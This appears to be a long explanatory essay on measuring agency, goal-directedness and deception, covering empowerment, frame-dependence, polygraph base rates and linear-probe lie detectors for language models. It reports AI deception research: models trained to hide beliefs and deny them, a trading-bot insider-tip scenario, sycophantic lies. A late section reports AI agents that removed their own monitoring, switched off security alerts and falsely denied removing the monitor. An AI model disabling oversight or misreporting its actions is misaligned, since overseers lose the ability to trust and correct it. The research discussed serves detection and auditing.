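In one test, a language model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement contained a random error. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its mistakes. They then simulated a builder that made mistakes of that size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. If a random tower averages 15 cm, this builder reaches 18 cm and the model reaches 17 cm, the model scores (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.67.

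Most of the eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested in early 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements when they had to build something afterwards than when measuring was the whole task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on four kinds of task, which suggests the score reflects a fairly stable trait. These models are now old, so the method matters more than their individual scores.

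The method assumes that a model tries its hardest on the small tasks used to estimate its abilities. If the model holds back on those tasks too, researchers will underestimate what it can do and overestimate its goal-directedness. The method also measures goal-directedness only toward the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short may take few measurements because it is pursuing brevity instead.

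A working thermostat would score 1 on this formula because it uses all of its ability to keep the temperature steady. A language model that gave up early on a hard research problem might score 0.6. Few people would conclude that the thermostat has more agency.

### Other measures

In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed calculating the probability that a system is an agent and not just a device. Their method gives more weight to simpler goals, with simplicity measured by program length, so the result depends on the choice of reference machine, as it does for universal intelligence. The probability also doesn't measure how much agency a system has. If we are 99 per cent sure that a mouse is an agent and 60 per cent sure that an octopus is, it doesn't follow that the mouse has more agency.

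Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that adapts when the workings of its environment change. This has an advantage over MEG, because a real goal should still predict behaviour when the surroundings change, while an accidental pattern may not. But the definition gives only a yes-or-no answer. It also depends on labelling some variables in the causal model as "mechanisms", without defining what makes something a mechanism. MacDermott and colleagues show that the mouse counts as an agent in a model with these labels but not in an essentially identical model without them.

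In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compare policies chosen at random with policies that are nearly optimal for randomly chosen rewards. A classifier estimates the probability that a new policy belongs to the optimised group, and the policy's score is the odds, so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In simulated worlds with ten states, the best clue was whether a policy stayed in the same place, which optimised policies did less often.

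Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned versions of the language model LLaMA-2, giving some feedback on every token and others on only a few. A classifier could use the models' internal activity to tell these versions apart, even on a second set of mathematics problems. This shows that training leaves a detectable trace, but not that sparser feedback makes a model more goal-directed, which is a further assumption. They acknowledge that ground truth for goal-directedness is hard to establish.

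### Control without a goal

Empowerment, a measure introduced in 2005, does not require choosing a goal. It is the amount of information that a system's actions can carry about what happens later. An agent that can move in four directions, each leading to a different square, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment over its next position. If walls surround it, every choice leaves it where it was, so its empowerment is 0.

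*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates a version of empowerment based on the actions an agent actually takes. The researchers tested language model agents in puzzles, on websites and in simulated customer service. In three of four kinds of web task, higher empowerment went with better performance. Empowerment also rose when an agent entered a valid password and gained control of an administrator's page. The estimate could help people monitor AI agents, because the researchers didn't have to specify in advance that logging in was important.

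An agent can also have high empowerment while doing its task badly. When three versions of one model handled requests from a shop's customers, the weaker versions scored higher because they invented invalid commands. These commands produced many different error messages, and the method counted this variety as influence over the environment. On another task, a model that often went to outside websites scored fairly high but failed at its work. Song and colleagues conclude that empowerment measures an agent's effect on its environment, whether or not that effect advances the task.

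Empowerment is better understood as a measure of control than as a substitute for MEG. A person who can go anywhere may want to stay at home, and a thermostat with only two options may achieve its goal perfectly.

### Which cheese, and whose goal

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of these methods measures an objective property. They imagine a mouse searching for cheese in a place that has none. MEG gives the mouse a score of 0 because nothing it does can affect whether it gets cheese. A mouse with no interest in cheese would also score 0. A score of 0 may therefore just mean that the situation provides no evidence.

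Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what the mouse's goal is. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. In a cage where cheese is the only food, all three goals predict the same movements and so get the same score. Offering the mouse bread would help separate these goals, but a researcher can always describe the goal in finer detail. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder, because each may act on what it expects the other to do. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone.

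This goes too far if it means every description is equally good. Some goals predict what an animal does in new situations and others don't, and that difference depends on the animal. But they are right that a score is incomplete until someone states which goal and model it refers to.

### Four choices about a thermostat

Abel and colleagues argue more broadly that any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame, a set of choices made before anyone judges the system. They divide agency into four conditions and argue that each involves such a choice.

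| Condition | Choice | How the answer can change for a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| It is separate from its surroundings | Where to draw the boundary | The system could be the box on the wall, or the box together with the boiler |
| It is the source of its own actions | Which causes to include | The switching seems to start in the thermostat, unless the model includes the engineer who set its rule |
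| It has a goal | What counts as a meaningful goal | Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 °C could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 °C |
| It adapts | Which changes count | It turns the heating on when the room gets cold, but its rule for doing so never changes |

The argument about goals has the most support. A well-known result in machine learning is that any behaviour is consistent with a system that values every outcome equally. To infer goals from behaviour, an observer therefore needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or useful predictions. The observer also has to draw a boundary around the system and choose a level of detail. This resembles the problem of choosing units and time steps for phi, although IIT claims to settle that by choosing the ones that maximise phi.

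Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and they haven't yet defined a reference frame mathematically. Their examples show that whether some systems count as agents depends on the frame, but not that this is true of every system. A rock might not count as an agent in any frame that anyone has reason to use. They also call the choices arbitrary, yet they suggest that researchers might select frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour. If that worked, some frames would be better than others.

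### An objection and a rival

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. They propose classifying systems by how they process information. Class I systems respond only to the present input, Class II systems also have a memory, and in Class III systems the rules for responding change with experience. In their view, only Class III systems can be agents, but being in Class III isn't enough to make a system an agent.

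However, their classification puts classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use both names for devices that switch heating fully on or off. Many such thermostats turn the heating on at one temperature, say 19 °C, and off at a higher one, say 21 °C. At 20 °C, the output depends on which limit the room reached last, so the device has a simple memory. An observer who leaves this memory out of the description will put the thermostat in the lower class.

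The border of Class III has a similar problem. A learning program changes its responses as it adjusts its internal settings. But someone could count those settings as part of its memory and describe the whole program as following one fixed rule, which would put it in Class II. This is the choice about adaptation that Abel and colleagues describe, so the classification by Kagan and colleagues still depends on the frame.

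### Agency compared with velocity

A quantity can depend on a frame of reference without being subjective. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h has a speed of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and physicists have a rule for converting one into the other. Observers in both frames also agree on some facts, such as whether two trains collide.

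Stating the frame does the same for agency, up to a point. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) treats all its measures as relative to a frame, meaning the choices about what to observe, how to group the system's states and how far ahead to look. It compares systems only when these choices match. Two robots that do the same job in the same simulated world can meet this condition. If one scores higher under every reasonable frame, researchers have good reason to trust the ranking.

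Matching the frames for a mouse and a language model is much harder. One decision could be a step or a whole journey for the mouse, and a token, a command or a whole task for the model. This choice can change MEG enormously. A thermostat that makes one decision an hour can score up to 16.6 a day, while one that makes a decision every minute can score up to 998, even if both keep the room equally warm. Dividing by the upper limit would remove this difference, but nobody has a general rule for converting scores between frames, like the one physicists have for speed. Frame-dependence is therefore manageable when comparing similar systems, but it is a serious obstacle to a single scale for every kind of system.

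### Several scores instead of one

Agency is hard to measure partly because the word covers several properties. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) distinguishes four levels of agency and notes that discussions of free will usually assume the highest. Researchers who have different levels in mind may disagree about whether a system has agency even if they agree on every other fact about it.

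López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, separate four conditions that people often confuse:

- autonomy, which means regenerating the parts and limits that keep the system going
- goal-directedness, which means maintaining the conditions it needs to survive
- agency, which means using anticipation of possible futures to adjust how it deals with its surroundings
- open-endedness, which means changing what it can do and what counts as success

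One theory of biological agency holds that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour, but for different reasons. A cell maintains the processes that keep it alive, while a thermostat's target comes from its designer or user. The theory offers a provisional profile of several measurable signs instead of an all-or-nothing verdict on whether a system is an agent. Because the profile is based on biological agency, a language model might do poorly on it simply for not having to maintain a body.

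In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) argues that task completion alone isn't enough to judge AI assistants. He names five elements of agency, including perception, intent and feedback, and holds that a system lacking any one of them isn't an agent, however strong the others are. He also wants to assess whether an assistant refrains from acting when it should. An assistant that interrupts its user all day might score well on activity and badly on judgement, and averaging the two scores would hide this. The paper is theoretical and reports no tests.

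A profile keeps scores separate, so a strength in one area is less likely to hide a missing ability than it is in a general intelligence score that adds the parts together. It can also show how two systems differ without implying that either has more agency overall. But each score still needs a stated frame and evidence that it measures what its name suggests, because six unvalidated scores are no more trustworthy than one.

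### Comparing behaviour with internal maps

Looking inside a system could help determine why it fails. Rajcic and Søgaard examined up to 1,000 simple networks, each trained on one of two tasks, but their classifiers couldn't identify a network's task from its weights. Goals may therefore be hard to read from a system's internals, although a network's activity while it works may be more informative than its weights.

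Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied such activity in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model with published weights. The model had to reach a goal square on grids of different sizes. It always chose the best move on grids without obstacles, but only 66.6 per cent of the time in the most complex mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly change its performance, which suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

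The researchers also added a key that served no purpose. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves on these grids were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A score based only on the stated goal would count these moves as errors without showing that something else may have been attracting the model.

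Arghal and colleagues then trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The maps had only about 75 per cent of squares correct, but usually placed the goal close to its true position. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map. The model may therefore have been pursuing the goal with inaccurate information about where things were. Some of these moves could have matched the map by chance, because in an open grid two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to a goal, wherever it is.

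It is also uncertain whether the model uses the map. When the researchers changed the model's activity in one layer at the places where they had read the map, its moves stayed the same. They could influence its moves only by changing all the layers at once.

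## Measuring deception in animals, people and AI models

Researchers who worry that AI systems may have hidden goals also want to know when those systems are deceiving people. A single measure of deception would need a definition that works for insects, people and language models, but existing definitions differ on which of them deceive.

### Three definitions

Biologists usually call a signal deceptive if it benefits the sender by misleading the receiver, even if the sender doesn't intend or understand anything. Philosophers usually require an intention. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a common definition, in which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share.

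In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues turned this into a formal definition for AI, using causal models of games. The definition refers only to behaviour:

- An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had seen that the statement is true, and would act differently if it saw that the statement was false.
- An agent intends an outcome if it chose its policy to bring the outcome about, and would accept a different policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.
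- Agent S deceives agent T about a statement if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the statement, and S doesn't believe it.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only that army knows which. It can defend or retreat. A second army sees what it does and wants to attack only if the first is weak. The first army gets 2 points if the second army doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

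The first army does best if it always defends, and the second if it attacks only when the first retreats. If the first army is weak, it gets 2 points by defending, but if it retreats, it is attacked and gets 1. When the weak army defends, the second army has a false belief, because it holds back as it would from a strong army but would attack if it saw the weakness. The weak army intends this result, because it would retreat and get all 3 points if the second army were certain not to attack.

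The weak army doesn't believe that it is strong, so it meets the last condition too. By this definition it doesn't believe that it is weak either, because it defends in both cases. "Belief" here covers only what affects an agent's decisions, which is narrower than the everyday meaning.

In a game this small, a program can check every possible case and identify deception without error. The program needs a complete list of the players' options and payoffs, which nobody has for a language model in ordinary use.

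### A firefly, a car seller and a chatbot

Females of some *Photuris* firefly species mimic the flashes that females of another genus use to answer courting males, and eat the males that approach. Suppose also that a man selling his car tells a buyer it has never been in a crash, although he knows it has, and the buyer believes him. Finally, suppose a chatbot tells a user that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, a common error in its training text.

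| Case | Biological definition | Philosophical definition | Causal definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefly | Deceives | Probably doesn't | Depends on who counts as the agent |
| Car seller | Deceives | Deceives | Deceives, if he would be honest when a sale was certain |
| Chatbot | Depends on what counts as a benefit | Doesn't deceive | Doesn't deceive |

The male firefly has a false belief in the causal sense, because he approaches as he would approach a mate. Whether the female intends to cause this belief depends on whether she would stop flashing if males came anyway. If her flash is a fixed reflex, she would keep flashing. Over many generations, however, natural selection would probably remove a useless signal. The answer could therefore depend on whether the agent is taken to be one insect or the evolving species, much as the choice of boundary can change a judgement about agency.

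The chatbot does not intend to mislead and, as far as it believes anything, it believes the error. But if training rewarded answers that users liked, and users liked this one, the error may have spread in a similar way to the firefly's flash, and a biologist could reasonably call that deception.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a 1986 classification of animal deception to separate several levels. A stick insect deceives through the shape of its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs to influence what the other players believe. Smith and colleagues want detectors for the poker player's kind of deception, because an AI system that deceives strategically might also behave well during tests. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to the opossum,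 so a detector that catches its wrong answers might not catch strategic deception.

Detecting lies is different from detecting deception in general. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. For example, a car seller could mislead a buyer by truthfully saying that he had never crashed the car, when the previous owner had. A detector of false statements might miss this.

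### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions. According to the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), fear of being judged deceptive affects these responses, but honest people can feel that fear too. Some evidence suggests that truthful members of stigmatised groups respond as examiners expect liars to. If so, the test lacks measurement invariance, like the arithmetic test with problems about cricket.

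The council estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies of specific incidents, typically mock crimes. The tests distinguished lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". The council decided that these results didn't justify using the polygraph to screen employees. Someone accused of taking a file knows whether they took it, but an employee asked whether they have ever revealed secret information may not know what counts.

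Screening would have a further problem even with a better test. The council imagined 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. This index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The council considered 0.90 higher than anyone could expect from real polygraph screening.

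| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail, out of 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail, out of 9,990 | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Share of all results that are correct | 84.0% | 99.5% |

The low cut-off flags about 200 loyal employees for every spy it catches. The high cut-off is correct for 99.5 per cent of employees but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing everyone without a test would be correct for 99.9 per cent of employees but would miss all ten spies.

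The cause is the low base rate, the share of people tested who are spies. If b is the base rate, then

share of alarms that are correct = sensitivity × b / [sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)].

At the low cut-off, the test has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.84. If the base rate b is 0.001, the share of positive results that are correct is 0.0008 / (0.0008 + 0.1598), or 0.5 per cent. For a group of criminal suspects of whom half are guilty, the share at the same cut-off is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.08), or 83 per cent. The National Research Council reported the same figure for suspects and found that the base rate affects the number of false alarms per spy far more than the test's accuracy does.

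Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The polygraph has no such follow-up. The council therefore advised agencies that insist on polygraph screening to treat a failed test as a reason to investigate, and never as sufficient grounds to act against an employee.

### Looking for lies in a model's activations

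A language model has no heart rate, but researchers can record its activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ.

Here the a's are activations and the w's are weights. Researchers choose the weights using examples they have labelled honest or deceptive, so that deceptive ones get higher scores. They then set a cut-off.

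The best-known study of this kind is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They trained one probe on true facts, each placed after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be dishonest, and another on short role-play scenarios. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) explains that Goldowsky-Dill's team then tested the probes where a model deceived without being told to. In one test, the model plays a trading bot that receives a confidential tip. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information.

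Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the cut-off so that the probe gave false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary chat answers, and reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and could match this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, but the code had set the cut-off using individual tokens pooled from all the answers. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of deceptive answers in the role-play data, down from 96 per cent.

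Both figures are far above the 1 per cent false-alarm rate, so the probe picks up something related to deception in these tests. But if deception were rare, most of its alarms would be false, as with the polygraph. Suppose a company applies the corrected probe to a million answers a day, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe would catch about 73 of these and flag about 10,000 honest answers, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct.

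### Probes that respond to something other than truth

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) shows how a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as cities and animals. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of new statements about science, but only 37 to 41 per cent of negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on negated statements to only 53 to 60 per cent.

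They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that accompanies truth in simple positive sentences. Later researchers largely solved this problem by training probes on positive and negated statements together, but probes can still respond to other things that usually accompany truth.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who thinks that the Sun goes round the Earth. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In the first test, the true answers followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and the false answers followed an instruction to play the character. A probe could do well here just by telling the two instructions apart. In the second test, both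 kinds of answer followed the instruction to play the character.

The third test separated whether an answer was correct from whether it followed instructions. The model had to calculate 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probe then scored a correct answer in the wrong brackets, (13), and a wrong answer in the right ones, [11]. The table gives results for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, on the same index as the polygraph example. AI researchers call this index AUROC.

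| What the probe learned from | Characters, different instructions | Characters, same instruction | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (2025 study) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Role-play scenarios (2025 study) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Facts, including instructions to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

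An index of 0.03 means the probe almost always rated the obedient false answer as more honest than the disobedient true one. Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.5 on this test. The eighth scored 0.96, but it ranked answers backwards on the first test, so it isn't a reliable exception.

The new probe's perfect score on obedience is unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues trained it on cases where obeying an instruction meant giving a false answer. Its score of 0.98 on the characters is better evidence, because its training did not include them. Other confounders probably remain. On the model Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on obedience and on two similar tests, but only 0.17 on characters with the same instruction.

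### Transfer to other lies and other models

Some results suggest that deception looks similar inside different models. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, and that probes also transferred between model families. The models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and all the lies followed an instruction to lie.

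Transfer between kinds of lie is less reliable. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any of five kinds of true and false statement worked on the other four, but missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A single probe trained on every kind did well on all of them, but training it required examples of each kind, which researchers won't have for a kind of lie nobody has seen.

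Building a separate probe for each kind of deception doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe designed for a given kind was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases. Several kinds were easy for many of the probes to detect, possibly because the probes shared a more general signal of deceptive intent.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that adding training examples lowered the index on unfamiliar kinds of lie by about 0.02 on average. A likely reason is that a probe trained on instructed lies partly learns to recognise the instruction, and gets better at this with more examples.

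Cooney and colleagues tested transfer more broadly with four detectors. The first two were the probe from the 2025 study and the "Did you lie?" probe. The third used the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions, and the fourth was another language model that read the tested model's written reasoning. When prompts led 31 models to lie, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

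The researchers then trained 13 models to conceal something, so they knew the truth behind each lie. One kind of model assumed that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The next table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Lies from training |
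|---|---|---|
| Probe from the 2025 study | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The model that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, partly because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

The 2025 probe still ranked a lie from a model trained to lie above an honest answer 75 per cent of the time, so the models' activations held some useful information. Its balanced accuracy was near chance because a cut-off set on ordinary chat didn't suit these models. The usual PCI-ST threshold had a similar problem with healthy older people.

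The 2025 probe again performed at chance when the researchers used a prompt instead of training to make a model conceal gender in the same way, so training wasn't the only cause of the failure. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in this test. Cooney and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful alongside other ways of auditing a model, but they don't think present detectors can support a claim such as "there is at most a 5 per cent chance that this model believes it has a hidden goal".

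### Whether the test examples are really lies

All these scores depend on correct labels. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, addressed the common error of labelling every false statement dishonest. They first find out what a model believes, then pressure it to say something else. A chatbot that repeats the 10 per cent myth both times is inaccurate but honest, while one that first answers correctly and then repeats the myth under pressure is dishonest. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark as having more than 1,500 examples in six categories, including invented statistics and requests for disinformation. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

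MASK separates honesty from accuracy well, but it is less clear that the answers it counts as dishonest are deceptive. In one example from Smith and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent, and the president asks whether there has been a security breach. The model denies it, but also describes its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. If it is writing a story, its denial is no more deceptive than an actor's false lines on stage. When Smith and colleagues asked models how plausible MASK's prompts were, most rated them much less plausible than real prompts, although the question itself may have made the models suspicious.

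A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, it kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning and was hard to persuade otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe this, its false statements about its identity were honest. A deception detector would then be right not to flag them, but a benchmark built on the assumption that the model still believed it was Gemini would count this as a miss.

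Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, covers a wider range of lies. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), it has 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, in seven data sets. Cooney and colleagues note that detectors came close to chance in many of its settings, but they found problems with some labels. In one data set, a model learns that a correct answer would help someone cause harm. The benchmark labels its answer a lie if it then answers wrongly but answered correctly without this pressure. An AI checker disagreed with the supposedly correct answer for 34 per cent of these lies and 13 per cent of the honest answers. The checker makes mistakes too, but labelling errors on this scale could make a good detector score poorly.

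In an earlier version of that test, Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 often gave a wrong answer and then told the user it had done so on purpose, which is closer to an odd form of refusal than to deception.

Newer tests improve on both benchmarks. The persona data from von Klinski and colleagues show whether a probe responds to truth or to an instruction. Cooney and colleagues checked whether some of the models they trained acted on hidden beliefs in unfamiliar situations. The later version of the gender model did so in 78 per cent of cases. *The Geometry of Lies* also uses Aletheia's Quest, a 2026 competition that ranks detectors by their average score on ten unseen data sets.

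Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity that none of these tests removes. To label a statement as a lie, researchers must already have some way to find out what the model believes. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method can reveal, which may exclude the most dangerous ones.

### An agent that denied removing its monitor

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case that shows how hard this labelling can be outside the laboratory. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that, while moving a program to a new system, an AI agent removed the software monitoring the agent to match another version of the code. It then falsely told the user that it hadn't removed the monitor. Three days earlier, an agent on a different task had switched off security alerts because it misapplied an instruction not to send messages.

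OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, where the agents pushed too hard to finish their tasks, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company hadn't ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring.

The denial was false, but that alone doesn't make it deceptive. The agent may have known what it had done and wanted to hide it. It may have lost track of one change among many and made a mistake like the chatbot's. Or training may have taught it to report that a job went as expected, whatever happened, which would be closer to the opossum's behavior. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so ignorance is less likely. But an agent can consider something early in a long task and still describe it wrongly at the end.

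Ward and colleagues' definition suggests an experiment in which engineers repeat the task many times and, in half the runs, tell the agent that it may remove the monitor. If the false denials were just as common in those runs, concealment would be a poor explanation. If they disappeared, it would be more likely that the agent had made them to influence the user.

A probe couldn't currently show whether the agent was lying, because a high score might mean only that the probe was responding to a broken instruction, as in the test with brackets. OpenAI says it is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. These could show how often agents remove a monitor and under what conditions, which the company needs to know even if this denial was an honest mistake.

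## The warning signs, applied to three recent proposals

Probes for deception and complexity scores for brains have both run into trouble with cut-offs set on other populations. Faults like this recur in metrics from quite different fields, so they can serve as warning signs when a new metric appears. Readers can look for them by asking eight questions:

1. Does the ranking change with an arbitrary choice? A new reference machine can reverse the order in which universal intelligence ranks two agents.
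2. Is the quantity computed the quantity defined? Researchers have published many stand-ins for phi, but nobody has computed phi itself for a brain.
3. Does a trivial system score high, and do proponents explain the verdict away afterwards? A large enough grid of logic gates has an enormous phi.
4. Does anyone use a cut-off outside its calibration population? All the living samples behind the assembly index's threshold of 15 came from Earth.
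5. Do measures built on the same idea disagree? Six measures related to phi responded differently to shared noise.
6. Is the only check agreement with the authors' intuitions? Legg and Hutter supported their formula partly by showing that it ranks a few simple agents plausibly.
7. Would any observation count against it? Critics of integrated information theory doubt that any would count against its core claims.
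8. Can someone raise the score without changing the property? A thermostat that makes a decision every minute instead of every hour can score 60 times as high on goal-directedness.

The last question also applies to routine laboratory measurements. In many experiments on consciousness, people report whether they saw a faint image, and researchers compare brain activity between "yes" and "no" answers. Someone who becomes more willing to answer "yes" can change that comparison without seeing any better. According to *Response to comment on 'Criterion placement threatens the construct validity'* (2025), such shifts influence neural measures of consciousness.

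### Intelligence density

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a score for any physical system, from a logic gate to a human brain. The score, which he calls intelligence density, is

log₂ N / C.

N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help describe the other. C is the length in bits of a full description of the system, such as the length of a program or the total size of a neural network's weights. Choi writes that density, like temperature, comes in degrees and that every physical system has some value of it.

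The formula is meant to distinguish memorising from knowing. A pupil who memorises products needs a new entry for each one, while one who has learned long multiplication can use the same few rules for numbers of any length. Choi applies this to a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which stores a reply to every possible conversation. With 100-word conversations and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the machine needs 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, so its density is practically zero however well it talks. Universal intelligence depends only on behaviour, so it can't distinguish memorising from knowing.

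The next table uses Choi's figures. The last row combines his estimate for the brain, 10¹⁴ bits, with his count of possible 100-word texts.

| System | N | C in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR gate | 2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Stored table of single-digit products | 10² | 700 | 0.009 |
| Multiplication program, 1-digit numbers | 10² | 800 | 0.008 |
| Multiplication program, 30-digit numbers | 10⁶⁰ | 800 | 0.248 |
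| Multiplication program, 31-digit numbers | 10⁶² | 800 | 0.256 |
| Human brain, 100-word replies | 10⁴⁰⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 0.00000000001 |

The multiplication program scores 6.6n/800 on n-digit numbers, so it overtakes a single XOR gate, which scores 0.25, only at 31 digits. The brain would have to give replies nearly two trillion words long to match the gate, and each reply would take about 24,000 years at 150 words a minute.

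Choi replies that his criterion is how the score grows, not how large it is. He counts a system as knowing a subject if its score would grow without limit as the problems get larger, while its description stays the same length. The gate accepts only two bits, so its score stays at 0.25, but the program's score keeps rising. A brain can't give infinitely long answers, so Choi treats the limit as an idealisation. In practice, he would test a system on problems too large for it to have stored the answers.

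Choi sets out this criterion in his introduction, so he didn't invent it to deal with the gate. But it gives only a yes-or-no answer, and an addition program and a human brain both pass. To compare systems that pass, Choi goes back to density, which scores the brain far below an addition program. He explains the brain's low score as a result of covering many subjects.

An even simpler program, which only repeats the two n-digit numbers that someone types in, also passes. Its outputs are as varied as its inputs and its length is fixed, so its score grows without limit as n increases. If the program is 100 bits long, it scores 6.6n/100, eight times as much as the multiplication program. Choi defines density relative to a subject, so he could answer that the program knows only copying. That would be consistent, but it would mean that a system can know a subject with almost no intelligence in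 the ordinary sense.

### How Choi counts outputs and description length

Choi defines N by outputs, but for multiplication he counts pairs of inputs. There are 100 pairs of single digits but only 37 different products, because 3 × 4 and 2 × 6, for example, both make 12. For the gate, he counts the two outputs, although it has four possible pairs of inputs. If he counted inputs in both cases, the gate would score 0.5 and the program would overtake it at 61 digits. His test of independence doesn't settle what to count for the gate, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which a change of reference machine can shift by far more than the one bit in each of the gate's outputs.

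How C is measured can reverse the conclusion. A circuit that adds n-bit numbers needs more gates as n grows, so Choi gives it a constant score. He concludes that the circuit computes addition without knowing it, while a program that gives the same answers does know it. But the circuit can be a chain of identical units, and the instruction to chain 1,000 of them is hardly longer than the instruction to chain ten. If C is the length of the shortest description, it barely grows with n, and the circuit also counts as knowing addition.

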